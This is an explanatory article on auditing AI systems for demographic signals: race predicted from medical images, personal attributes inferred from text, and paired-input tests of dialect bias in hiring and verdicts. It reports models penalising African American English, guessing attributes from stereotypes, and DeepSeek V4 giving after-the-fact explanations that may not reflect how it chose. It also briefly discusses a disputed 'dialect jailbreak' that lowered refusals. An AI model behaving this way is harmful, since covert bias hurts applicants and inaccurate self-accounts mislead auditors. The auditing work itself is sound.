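Gichoya and colleagues report AUCs for predicting race of 0.91 to 0.99 from X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT and 0.81 from mammography, though the hand X-ray result is 0.91 in one table and 0.87 in another. A model trained on MIMIC-CXR identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.98 on that collection, 0.96 on CheXpert and 0.98 on the Emory images. The CT model was trained on scans from only 512 patients and transferred less well. Its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from two other sources.

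### Excluding explanations one at a time

Black patients in the United States have higher rates of some diseases than white patients, and higher average bone density. A model that seems to detect race might therefore be detecting disease or bone density. If so, that factor should predict race well without the image, and the model should do worse once researchers hold the factor constant or remove it. Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible factors in one or both of these ways.

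| Suspected explanation | AUC for race from the explanation alone | AUC of the image predictor with the explanation held constant or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 within bands of body-mass index |
| Recorded diagnoses | 0.61 at most | 0.95 for Black patients with no recorded finding |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | Not reported |
| Bone density | Not reported | 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 on CheXpert for Black patients |
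| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.65 | Not reported |

To remove bone density, the researchers capped the brightness of the images, because bone shows up brightest. They acknowledged that they could not check whether some bone remained visible.

However, a predictor trained on MIMIC-CXR images with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. The article's main text doesn't discuss this figure. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain some of the drop, but disease could also matter more than the 0.61 suggests.

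Weak explanations can also add up, just as weak proxies do. Suppose each clue gives a score that follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and the clues are independent. Together, *n* such clues have an AUC of Φ(√*n* × Φ⁻¹(*a*)), where *a* is the AUC of one clue and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *a* = 0.61, about 45 clues would reach 0.97. Gichoya and colleagues tested one combination, shown in the last row of the table, and accepted that a larger set could be partly responsible. The method can rule out only explanations that somebody has thought of and can measure.

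### Degrading and cropping the image

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to destroy the signal with low-pass filters, which keep broad shapes and remove fine detail, and high-pass filters, which do the opposite. They trained predictors on the filtered images, since one trained on clear images might fail on filtered ones only because they differ from its training data. Low-pass filtering made the predictors much worse only when it blurred the images badly. With high-pass filtering, the predictors still worked when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell they were looking at an X-ray.

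The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the images were shrunk to 160 × 160 pixels, and was still better than chance at 4 × 4. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

The researchers also divided each chest X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference to how well models predicted race, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. Models predicted race better from the area outside the lungs than from the lungs alone, but best from the full image. Information about race is therefore spread redundantly across these images, and a developer can't remove it by blacking out one region.

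Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether race can be predicted without information about shapes in the image. They counted how many pixels had each shade of grey, ignoring where those pixels were, and the counts still predicted race. The signal could come from the patient's body, the exposure or the software that processes the image, since all three affect the mix of greys.

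Cropping is more informative when the signal is concentrated. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a 2025 study of heart MRI scans, found that race remained highly predictable after the researchers removed the heart from the images, but became harder to predict when they cropped tightly around the heart. The race-predicting model's activity was highest in areas such as the fat under the skin and image artefacts (marks created by scanning), which are of little use to a model meant to outline the heart.

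### Why radiologists can't supervise the signal

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, an early version of the Gichoya study, warned against relying on the radiologists who check a model's output to notice if it treats one racial group differently. If a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, they wrote, radiologists working from the same images would not be able to tell.

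In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, to judge the sex, age band and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race. The researchers also trained a simple predictor on the internal features of CheXzero, a model that had learned from X-rays and the accompanying reports without demographic labels. The predictor identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Three radiologists are a small sample, and they had no practice at the task, so people might be able to learn some of the cues.

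If a model misses a visible tumour, a radiologist can still spot it and overrule the model. But suppose the model misses 10% of tumours in white patients and 20% in Black patients. Each miss looks like an ordinary error, and radiologists typically don't have the patient's race in front of them, so they can't sort the errors by group. The hospital can detect the pattern only by linking the errors to its records of race and counting them by group.

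### How hospitals take the images

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the signal was not due to "proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest X-rays* (2024) challenged the claim about imaging by tracing some of the signal to how hospitals take and process the X-rays. View position was a major contributor, according to a summary in Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026).

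For a standard frontal chest X-ray, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters from behind. When a patient is too ill to stand, staff usually take the X-ray at the bedside, with the beam entering from the front, which makes the heart look larger. If a hospital takes 40% of one group's X-rays at the bedside and 20% of another's, the view alone predicts the group with an AUC of 0.60, even if the patients' anatomy doesn't differ between the groups.

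Lotter also linked these differences to diagnosis. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lotter reduced an underdiagnosis gap between racial groups by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view. A hospital can apply such thresholds without knowing any patient's race.

The original study had evidence against the explanation that its predictors relied on how the X-rays were taken. The predictors worked about as well when the researchers trained them on images from a single machine or hospital site. The researchers also argued that patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert all went through the same process in the same places, "presumably independently of race". Lotter's finding undermines that presumption, because staff in one hospital can still choose different views for different patients. The predictors' success at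 other hospitals doesn't rule out the explanation either. If several American hospitals take more bedside X-rays of one group, a predictor that uses the view will work in all of them.

The claim that imaging plays no part is therefore too strong. Body-mass index, recorded diagnoses and the other measured traits still don't account for most of the signal. Lotter traces part of the rest to imaging practice, but nobody has shown that imaging practice explains all of it.

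Cues to sex and age may also help models predict race from X-rays. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) trained a predictor on CheXpert to distinguish white from non-white patients, then tested it on sets of MIMIC-CXR images chosen to link race to sex. In the most extreme set, every white patient was a woman and every non-white patient was a man. The AUC fell to about 0.87, from 0.93 when race and sex were unlinked, and a similar test with age lowered it to about 0.85. The predictor was evidently using some cues to sex and age. Bachina and colleagues suggested that race prediction "may primarily be mediated" by such confounding features, but the predictor kept most of its ability even in the extreme tests.

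Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, used an AI system to describe how one set of X-rays differs from another. They trained a race classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, then gave the system two sets of images that the classifier had labelled with more than 95% confidence, one as white and the other as Asian. Many of the differences the system listed concerned treatment. For example, the white set had more images of implanted ports for delivering drugs. Seven of the top ten descriptions of the Asian set emphasised normal findings. Shen and colleagues concluded that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction.

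The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. A difference between two sets of images is worth investigating, but the classifier may not have used it. On a benchmark with known answers, the system's top-ranked description was right only about 47% of the time. Gichoya's predictor also did well on patients with no recorded finding, so illness can't be the whole explanation.

### Cropping to the lungs

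If much of the signal lies outside the lungs, a developer might reduce it by cropping. Sutariya and Petersen tested this in March 2026. They trained a model to diagnose diseases from MIMIC-CXR images, using one frontal X-ray per patient, and repeated the training with three kinds of preprocessing. One adjusted the contrast, another masked everything outside the lungs and a margin around them, and the third cropped the image to a rectangle containing both lungs. They then froze each diagnostic model and trained a small predictor to read race from its internal features. Their results, averaged over five training runs, are AUCs:

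| Preprocessing | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Contrast adjustment | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |
| Lung masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Lung cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |

On images from the hospital where the model was trained, cropping did not make race any harder to predict. On CheXpert, it lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely changed the AUC for diagnosis, from 0.742 to 0.738. Masking made race even harder to predict on CheXpert, but it also made diagnosis clearly worse.

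Gichoya's race figures are far higher because those predictors could adapt every layer to finding race, which shows what is recoverable from the image. Sutariya and Petersen measured what a diagnostic model happened to represent. Banerjee and colleagues had done the same with an earlier diagnostic model trained on MIMIC-CXR and obtained an AUC of 0.86. Part of the difference may come from the precautions that Sutariya and Petersen took even without preprocessing, such as excluding side views and randomly rotating and flipping the images during training.

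Cropping is easy and seems to do little harm to diagnosis, but the evidence that it makes a model fairer is weak. Sutariya and Petersen describe it as an effective way to reduce "racial shortcut learning", meaning a model's use of race as a shortcut to a diagnosis, but they measured how readable race was, not whether the diagnoses depended on it. With cropping, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but rose slightly on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.033 to 0.035.

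### Asking a general-purpose model

An auditor without labelled images might show an X-ray to a general-purpose AI model and ask about the patient. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (February 2026), Güler, Grieb and colleagues did this with hand X-rays of 65 patients with fractures. They asked four models, including GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for each patient's age and sex, five times per image. The age estimates were off by an average of 13 to 18 years, depending on the model. The models got the sex right 48.9% to 62.8% of the time, while answering "male" every time would have been right 69.2% of the time.

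That comparison is a little harsh, because the models had no information showing that most of the patients were male. But three of the four scored slightly below even the 50% expected from random guessing. The best score, 62.8%, has a margin of error of about 12 points because there were so few patients.

Newer models did little better when tested on wrist X-rays of 50 patients in March 2026. In *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography* (2026), Güler, Kraus and colleagues report average age errors of 13 to 21 years for five models, including ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models' accuracy on sex ranged from 43.6% to 64.4%, while always answering "male" would have been 56% accurate.

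These results are compatible with Gichoya's, whose predictor could identify race from hand X-rays. That predictor was trained on about 480 labelled hands, which adjusted it to whatever separated the groups. The general models received only a picture and a question, with no worked examples, and their earlier training probably did little to link the details of a wrist bone to a patient's sex. The attributes tested also differed, since Güler and colleagues did not ask about race.

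Yang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they used both methods on one model, CheXzero. The model can answer a question by comparing an X-ray with sentences such as "The patient's gender is female" and choosing the closest match. Its answers about sex, age and race were mostly better than chance, but worse than those of a simple predictor the researchers trained on its internal features, so those features contained more information about the patients than the model's answers showed.

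When a model fails to name an attribute, that is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't encoded the attribute. Güler and colleagues took the models' poor guesses about hands as a sign that the models were not using age or sex to detect fractures. In the wrist study, they concluded that current architectures don't encode enough about bone to support such guesses. Neither conclusion follows from the answers alone. To test them, an auditor would have to train a predictor on the models' internal activations, which the companies' public web interfaces don't expose.

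### What a successful prediction leaves open

An AUC of 0.98 shows that race can be recovered from the image, but it doesn't show whether a diagnostic model relies on race. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledged that their work "did not establish new disparities" in performance, but wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. They based this claim on error gaps in earlier studies. None of their own experiments changed the information about race in an image and compared the resulting diagnoses. Researchers can now attempt this with artificially generated images.

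Later evidence suggests that a model can rely very little on an attribute even when its features reveal it. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (June 2026) reports that race could be predicted from the features of chest X-ray models with an AUC of 0.83, but that removing it lowered the AUC for detecting medical findings by only 0.0015 on average. Race could still have raised some patients' scores and lowered others' with almost no effect on overall accuracy.

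## Testing whether text reveals the attribute

An auditor can test text much as they would test images, but usually without training a predictor, because general-purpose language models are good at guessing facts about a writer from a few paragraphs, though poor at guessing a patient's age and sex from an X-ray. The auditor collects texts from people who have stated their age, sex or ethnicity, deletes whatever the real process deletes, such as names, and checks whether a model can guess the attribute from the remaining text better than chance.

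### Cues in ordinary writing

People give away personal facts while writing about something else. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online comment about a "nasty intersection" where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4 deduced that the writer was from Melbourne, where hook turns are particularly common.

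Résumés contain many such cues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) lists languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggest a person's ethnicity or sex to readers in Singapore. Spelling and grammar can be cues too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 was asked who had written a review for *Nature Sustainability* and named the right person, partly because of British spelling and "faintly non-native syntax".

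| Kind of cue | Example | What it may suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Local words | "Hook turn" | Home city |
| Spelling and phrasing | British spelling with slightly unusual grammar | Country of education, first language |
| Membership | Patrol leader in the Girl Guides | Sex |
| Place | Volunteering at a mosque | Religion and, in Singapore, ethnicity |
| Hobby | Building custom PCs | Sex |
| Declared language | Tamil | Ethnicity |

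Some of these cues are little more than stereotypes. Plenty of women build PCs, for example. The topic of a text is also a poor guide to what the text reveals about its writer. Agarwalla and Sayer expected Reddit forums about feminism to reveal commenters' gender, but predictions there were weak. Forums about basic income and personal finance revealed more, partly because people there describe their own circumstances.

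Software can delete a name or nationality from a form by rule because each has its own field. Cues in sentences are harder to remove because they can appear anywhere, often alongside something the reader needs. For example, an employer may want to know that an applicant ran a dance group, but if the text says the group performed Bharatanatyam, an Indian dance, it also suggests the applicant's ethnicity.

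Staab and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could infer personal attributes from Reddit comments after a commercial Microsoft tool had removed places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers, among other things. Its accuracy at naming the writer's location fell from about 86% to 55%. Accuracy across five attributes fell from 85% to 44% when the attribute was easiest for a human to spot, but only from 78% to 64% when a human had to reason from context.

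### From Reddit profiles to newer models

The Reddit data came from 520 public profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016. Staab and colleagues asked nine models to infer eight attributes from each person's comments. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. When it could make three guesses, one of them was correct 95.2% of the time. The figures for its first guesses were:

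| Attribute | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

They estimated that the models did this at a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times as fast.

These figures measure how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader, because the researchers used their own readings of each profile as the correct answers. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and counted only attributes they were fairly sure of. They had usable answers for 1,066 of 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 people), or about a quarter. The study didn't measure how well GPT-4 would have guessed the rest, so the 85% accuracy may not hold for all eight attributes of a typical Reddit user.

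The newest models can sometimes name the writer. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts, with no web access and no list of candidates. It named the reviewer behind 55% of 15,136 peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public. It also gave the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Its success depended on how much the person had written online. It identified 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% by people who had not posted there in that time.

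Recognising a writer is a different skill from inferring a stranger's age or sex, but it can distort a test of that inference, because the model may recall the person's sex from memorised personal data. Desai and colleagues found that models can predict fairly well whom they will recognise. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the writers of about 60% of texts by people whose names they rated as very familiar, and at most 4% of texts by people they rated as unknown. An auditor could ask for the same ratings and leave out writers the model rates as familiar.

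Rewriting a text hides some of the cues. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of Reddit comments but keep their meaning, Opus 5.5's success rate at naming the writer fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. By the same reasoning, rewriting a résumé would disguise an applicant's phrasing but keep any mention of a mosque or the Girl Guides.

### Résumés without names

Tan and colleagues tested such cues on AI-written résumés for 100 real job advertisements in Singapore. They made 4,000 versions, all without names, by adding cues associated with men or women who were Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. The language models they tested recovered ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and sex with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. An F1 score combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right. A perfect score is 1.

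To find out which cues mattered, Tan and colleagues removed hobbies, then volunteering, then activities and finally languages. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score for ethnicity stayed around 0.97 or higher until they removed the languages, then dropped to 0.13. They concluded that the models inferred ethnicity mainly from the declared languages.

The order of removal undermines that conclusion. The researchers removed the languages last, when no other cues were left, so they never tested whether the models could guess ethnicity from the other cues alone. The experiment shows that declared languages are enough to reveal ethnicity, but not that they are necessary. Because cues such as "Tamil" and "volunteering at a Hindu temple" can reveal the same information about ethnicity, an auditor should test each kind of cue on its own as well as removing each from the full résumé.

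The order in which details are added also affects the results for sex. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 after activities were added, 0.86 after volunteering, and 0.98 after hobbies. Activities seem to matter most, but hobbies might have produced the largest gain if they had been added first.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, ran the missing test. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. Every version had the same language line, "English (Professional proficiency)", and the versions of each résumé differed only in a final section on community involvement, activities and interests. One version had no ethnic cues. The other 30 suggested one of five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese), with cues at three strengths: explicit, community-related and subtle. They wrote two texts for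 each combination of background and strength, so that a result would not depend on a single phrase.

Nine openly available models read each résumé without a job description and chose one of the five backgrounds or "cannot determine". On average, they identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. Every model was right every time when the cues were strongest, but success rates ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models when the cues were faintest. The three cue strengths had equal numbers of résumés, so the models must have averaged about 64% across the two weaker strengths.

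A résumé can therefore still reveal an applicant's ethnic background after an employer deletes the name, nationality and languages. Chen and Xiao held languages constant, so their results don't contradict the finding that declared languages reveal ethnicity. Researchers chose the cues in both studies, so neither shows how much real résumés reveal. The nine models were also fairly small, with 8 to 36 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the largest models may be better at detecting faint cues.

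These results concern only whether the attribute can be recovered from the text. The models' suitability scores barely differed between backgrounds, and an apparent bias when the models had to choose between résumés disappeared once Chen and Xiao allowed ties.

### Unmarked texts and the option to abstain

A model that answers "Anglo" whenever it finds no sign of another background will be right about every Anglo résumé without recognising any Anglo cues. Auditors can detect this by also testing an unmarked control, which is the same résumé with no ethnic cues. If the model answers "Anglo" for the control too, its success on the Anglo résumés is not evidence that it read the cues.

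Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, show how often models guess a writer's attributes when the text gives no evidence of them. They gave 18 models 212 ordinary questions, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked about the writer's sex, race, social class and education, and whether the writer lived in a city. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 named an attribute almost every time. Most models tended to answer that the writer was male, white, urban and well educated.

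GPT-5 nearly always declined to guess. Telling the other models to abstain when they lacked evidence eliminated most of their guesses about sex and race, so the wording of the prompt affects the result. Tan and colleagues told their models to make a "best guess based on stereotypes" and to answer "Unsure" only if a résumé had no cues at all. That is a reasonable test of what a model can infer, but it gives little evidence of what the model infers when nobody asks.

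Without a "cannot determine" option, a model choosing at random among five backgrounds would be right 20% of the time, and an auditor could not tell its guesses from weak recognition. With the option, the auditor needs to report how often the model answered as well as how often it was right. Suppose a model identified the intended background in 17 of Chen and Xiao's 200 résumés with faint cues, or 8.5%. If it named a background for only 20 résumés, it was right 85% of the time when it answered. If it named one for all 200, it did worse than the 20% expected from random guessing. Chen and Xiao report that their models tended to name a background even when the cues were faint, so the lowest success rates probably reflect many wrong guesses.

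People also use the "cannot determine" option. Tan and colleagues asked 32 professionals in Singapore to judge five résumés each. When the résumés had no cues, they chose that option for ethnicity 87.5% of the time. With all the cues, they chose it in only 6 of the 160 judgements and never mistook one ethnic group for another, so the full set of cues made ethnicity obvious to human readers as well.

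### Choosing the strength of the cues

Auditors can measure a cue's strength by comparing how common it is inside and outside a group. Suppose 5% of applicants have a Vietnamese background. If 10% of those applicants list a Vietnamese students' association and only 0.05% of the others do, an applicant who lists it has a 91% chance of having that background. A hobby mentioned by 30% of applicants with a Vietnamese background and 15% of the others is a much weaker cue, because it raises the chance only from 5% to about 10%.

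Testing with cues of several strengths avoids two mistakes. Differences in how well Chen and Xiao's nine models inferred ethnic background appeared only when the cues were faint, so an auditor who used only strong cues would have concluded that the models were equally good at it. An auditor who used only faint cues and tested only the weakest model might have concluded that removing names and languages was enough to prevent the inference.

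The right cue strength also depends on the audit's purpose. Faint cues are best for comparing models. To judge whether a redaction policy protects applicants, an auditor should instead count how many real applications mention an ethnic association, a place of worship or no such cue, and match those proportions in the test.

Even realistic cues can give a misleading result if the groups in the test are the same size. In a test with five equally common backgrounds, the hobby above would raise the chance of a Vietnamese background from 20% to 33%. Most real applicants with that hobby would still belong to other groups. A model that guesses the small group based on a faint cue will therefore be wrong more often in use than in the test.

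### Wrong guesses

A model can also do harm by guessing wrongly. Suppose a hiring tool marks down applicants whose writing it classifies as written by someone over 50, but its guesses are no better than chance, so it marks down 30% of both older and younger applicants. An audit that compares the two age groups will find no gap, even though the tool has penalised people based on inferred age.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) examined wrong guesses about age. Three students, a male of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45, had answered "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand on a community-college biology exam. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, calling happiness "a concept that has numerous interpretations". The 45-year-old joked about wanting season tickets for ice hockey.

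Lee asked six models to match the answers to the writers and to state their confidence. Lee included GPT-4o, from 2024, as an older model for comparison. Random matching would get a third of the answers right. In a separate test, the models estimated each writer's age without seeing the three options. Lee counted an estimate for the 17-year-old as correct if it was within three years or gave a range that included 17.

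| Model | Answers matched correctly | Average stated confidence | 17-year-old's answer matched to an adult | 17-year-old's age correct without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% | 0% |

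All 1,081 sessions in the study used the same three short texts on one topic. That many sessions can show how consistently a model judges those texts, but not how it would judge others. Lee also chose texts whose style was misleading, and did not test whether people would do better. The percentages are therefore not general error rates. Agarwalla and Sayer found that writing style helps predict whether someone is under 25. This is compatible with Lee's result, because a pattern that holds on average can still fail in individual cases, such as a teenager writing formally to a teacher.

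Context changed some of the guesses. When Lee said the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. That may be a sensible reaction, since most community-college students are adults. Reminding GPT-5.6 Sol that people adapt their style to their audience raised its accuracy from 63% to 84%, but the same reminder made no detectable difference to the three weakest models.

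The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right, with a correlation of 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong, and the other two showed no clear relationship. Confidence was much more useful when Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name writers. When the model reported confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time. Recognising a familiar writer may give a model better grounds for confidence than guessing a stranger's age from style. An auditor should check whether confidence tracks accuracy for the particular model and task before using confidence to filter guesses.

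The models' explanations were no better a guide to their reliability. After most of the matching sessions, Lee revealed the right answers and asked each model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, often to describe its own reasoning. Yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence when it first matched the answers. It could not have learned from these explanations, because each session started afresh. It also wrote them after seeing the right answers, so they may be plausible accounts of a known mistake rather than records of how it chose.

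## Testing whether decisions change with the attribute

A tool may infer an applicant's ethnicity from a résumé without using it in its decision. To find out whether the tool relies on ethnicity, an auditor can run a paired-input test, which means changing the details that indicate ethnicity, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the decision changes. Long before AI, researchers tested human employers this way by sending fictitious applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

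Suppose an auditor prepares 200 résumés in two versions, one listing a Chinese students' association and the other a general students' association, and submits all 400 to a screening tool. The tool treats both versions alike in 182 pairs. In 14 pairs it advances only the version with the general association, and in 4 only the version with the Chinese one. If the cue made no difference, those 18 pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Listing the Chinese association instead of the general one lowers the advancement rate by an estimated (14 − 4) ÷ 200, or 5 percentage points. Differences in experience or choice of job can't explain this gap, because the two versions of each résumé differ only in the association listed.

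### The steps of the test

1. Choose the cue, such as a name, a membership or a dialect. A changed decision shows only that the tool relies on that cue. Several unrelated cues to the same attribute make it more likely that the attribute matters, and a control cue such as a hobby shows how much any small edit changes the result.
2. Hold the rest fixed. Build every version from the same base application, and check that each group's cues appear with each application equally often.
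3. Randomise or balance the order. If the tool compares candidates, show each set in different orders so that no group benefits from its place in the list.
4. Allow ties, and report how often the tool uses them.
5. Repeat the test with many base applications and many versions of the cue, not just many runs of one prompt.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons, and choose the main one before seeing any results.
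7. Plant a disparity of known size and check that the test detects it.

The sixth step matters because an auditor who makes 36 comparisons and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time should expect about two false findings. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 84%. A common remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, uses each comparison's p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with 0.05 × *k* ÷ 36. The auditor then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold, and accepts that result and all those before it. A single strong result among 35 weak ones therefore needs a p-value of about 0.0014 or less to be accepted.

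An auditor can plant a disparity by lowering one group's scores after the tool has produced them, which tests whether the statistical analysis can detect a gap. The auditor can instead instruct the tool to prefer one group, which also tests whether the tool can detect the cue.

### Dialect as the cue

The best-known test of this kind on language models used dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and their translations into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They showed 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, one text at a time, without mentioning race, and measured how strongly each model linked the writer to particular adjectives, jobs and court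 verdicts.

The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

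These figures combine the translated pairs with a second set of tweets that differed in topic as well as dialect, so topic may have contributed to the gaps. However, Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave consistent results. To check whether the models penalized any departure from standard English, they also tested Appalachian English and texts with artificial errors. They concluded that a general penalty did not adequately explain the stereotypes.

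When the prompts named African Americans openly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor and found that training on human feedback had made the model's descriptions of African Americans more positive, but had no clear effect on its associations with their dialect. The study showed that an audit using only one cue to race can miss a bias that another cue reveals, although the test was unrealistic, since no court would decide a case on one tweet, and the models are now several generations old.

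Newer models show a similar split. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. The models judged people with Black-associated names hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with white-associated names, but they judged writers of African American English hireable 30.5 points less often than writers of the same content in standard English. All 19 models showed both patterns, so an auditor who tested only names would have found a slight advantage for Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that is easiest to audit.

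The size of the dialect penalty is less certain than it might seem from the more than 144,000 responses. The hireability result rests on 15 self-introductions, which Törnberg put to each model up to 50 times at settings that make its answers nearly the same each time. Törnberg also compared the dialect only with standard English, so some of the penalty may be for sounding informal in an introduction. A third version in casual standard English would help separate the effect of dialect from that of informality.

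Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the tweets in the same 2,019 pairs on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions less favourably even when shown one tweet at a time. The gap generally grew when they were shown both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect size rose by about half.

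Labelling the dialects widened the side-by-side gap further in two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the 2024 finding that models gave more favourable answers when race was mentioned openly. Both results could be right, because Hofmann and colleagues' open prompts named a group without showing any dialect, whereas these labels accompanied the dialect itself and identified the difference between the two tweets. The models were also rating traits, and a lower score for articulateness does not necessarily change a hiring decision.

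### Dialect compared with stated identity

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the effects of stated identity and dialect in one experiment. They asked two small, openly available models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean sales executive. In others he gave no introduction but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) or standard English. They measured whether the model answered, how close its answer was to Wikipedia's text, and how negative it was, but they did not test decisions about jobs or court cases.

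After allowing for differences between the sentence openings, Gemma declined to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. Qwen never declined. The prompts differed by one word, which makes this a clean paired-input result. But only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals, and the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt.

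Haq and Saldías also report a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect cut refusals to near zero, but their counts don't support this for African American English. Gemma evaded 630 prompts when the user said he was Black, 116 in African American English with no introduction, and 95 in standard English with no introduction. Most of the drop therefore came with removing the introduction, and African American English led to slightly more evasions than standard English. Singlish led to fewer, with 16. Separating the effects of dialect and introduction would have required testing each dialect both with and without an introduction.

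The models' answers were also slightly less similar to Wikipedia for users who said they were Black or Singaporean than for those who said they were white. When the prompts used dialect instead of stating the user's identity, this gap shrank for African American English and reversed slightly for Singlish. Answers to the dialect prompts were a little more negative in tone.

### How forbidding ties can create a gap

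Chen and Xiao found that the nine models they tested could often infer an applicant's background from the last section of a résumé. They also tested whether that section affected the models' preferences. When a model had to choose between a résumé with a minority cue and an Anglo comparator, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

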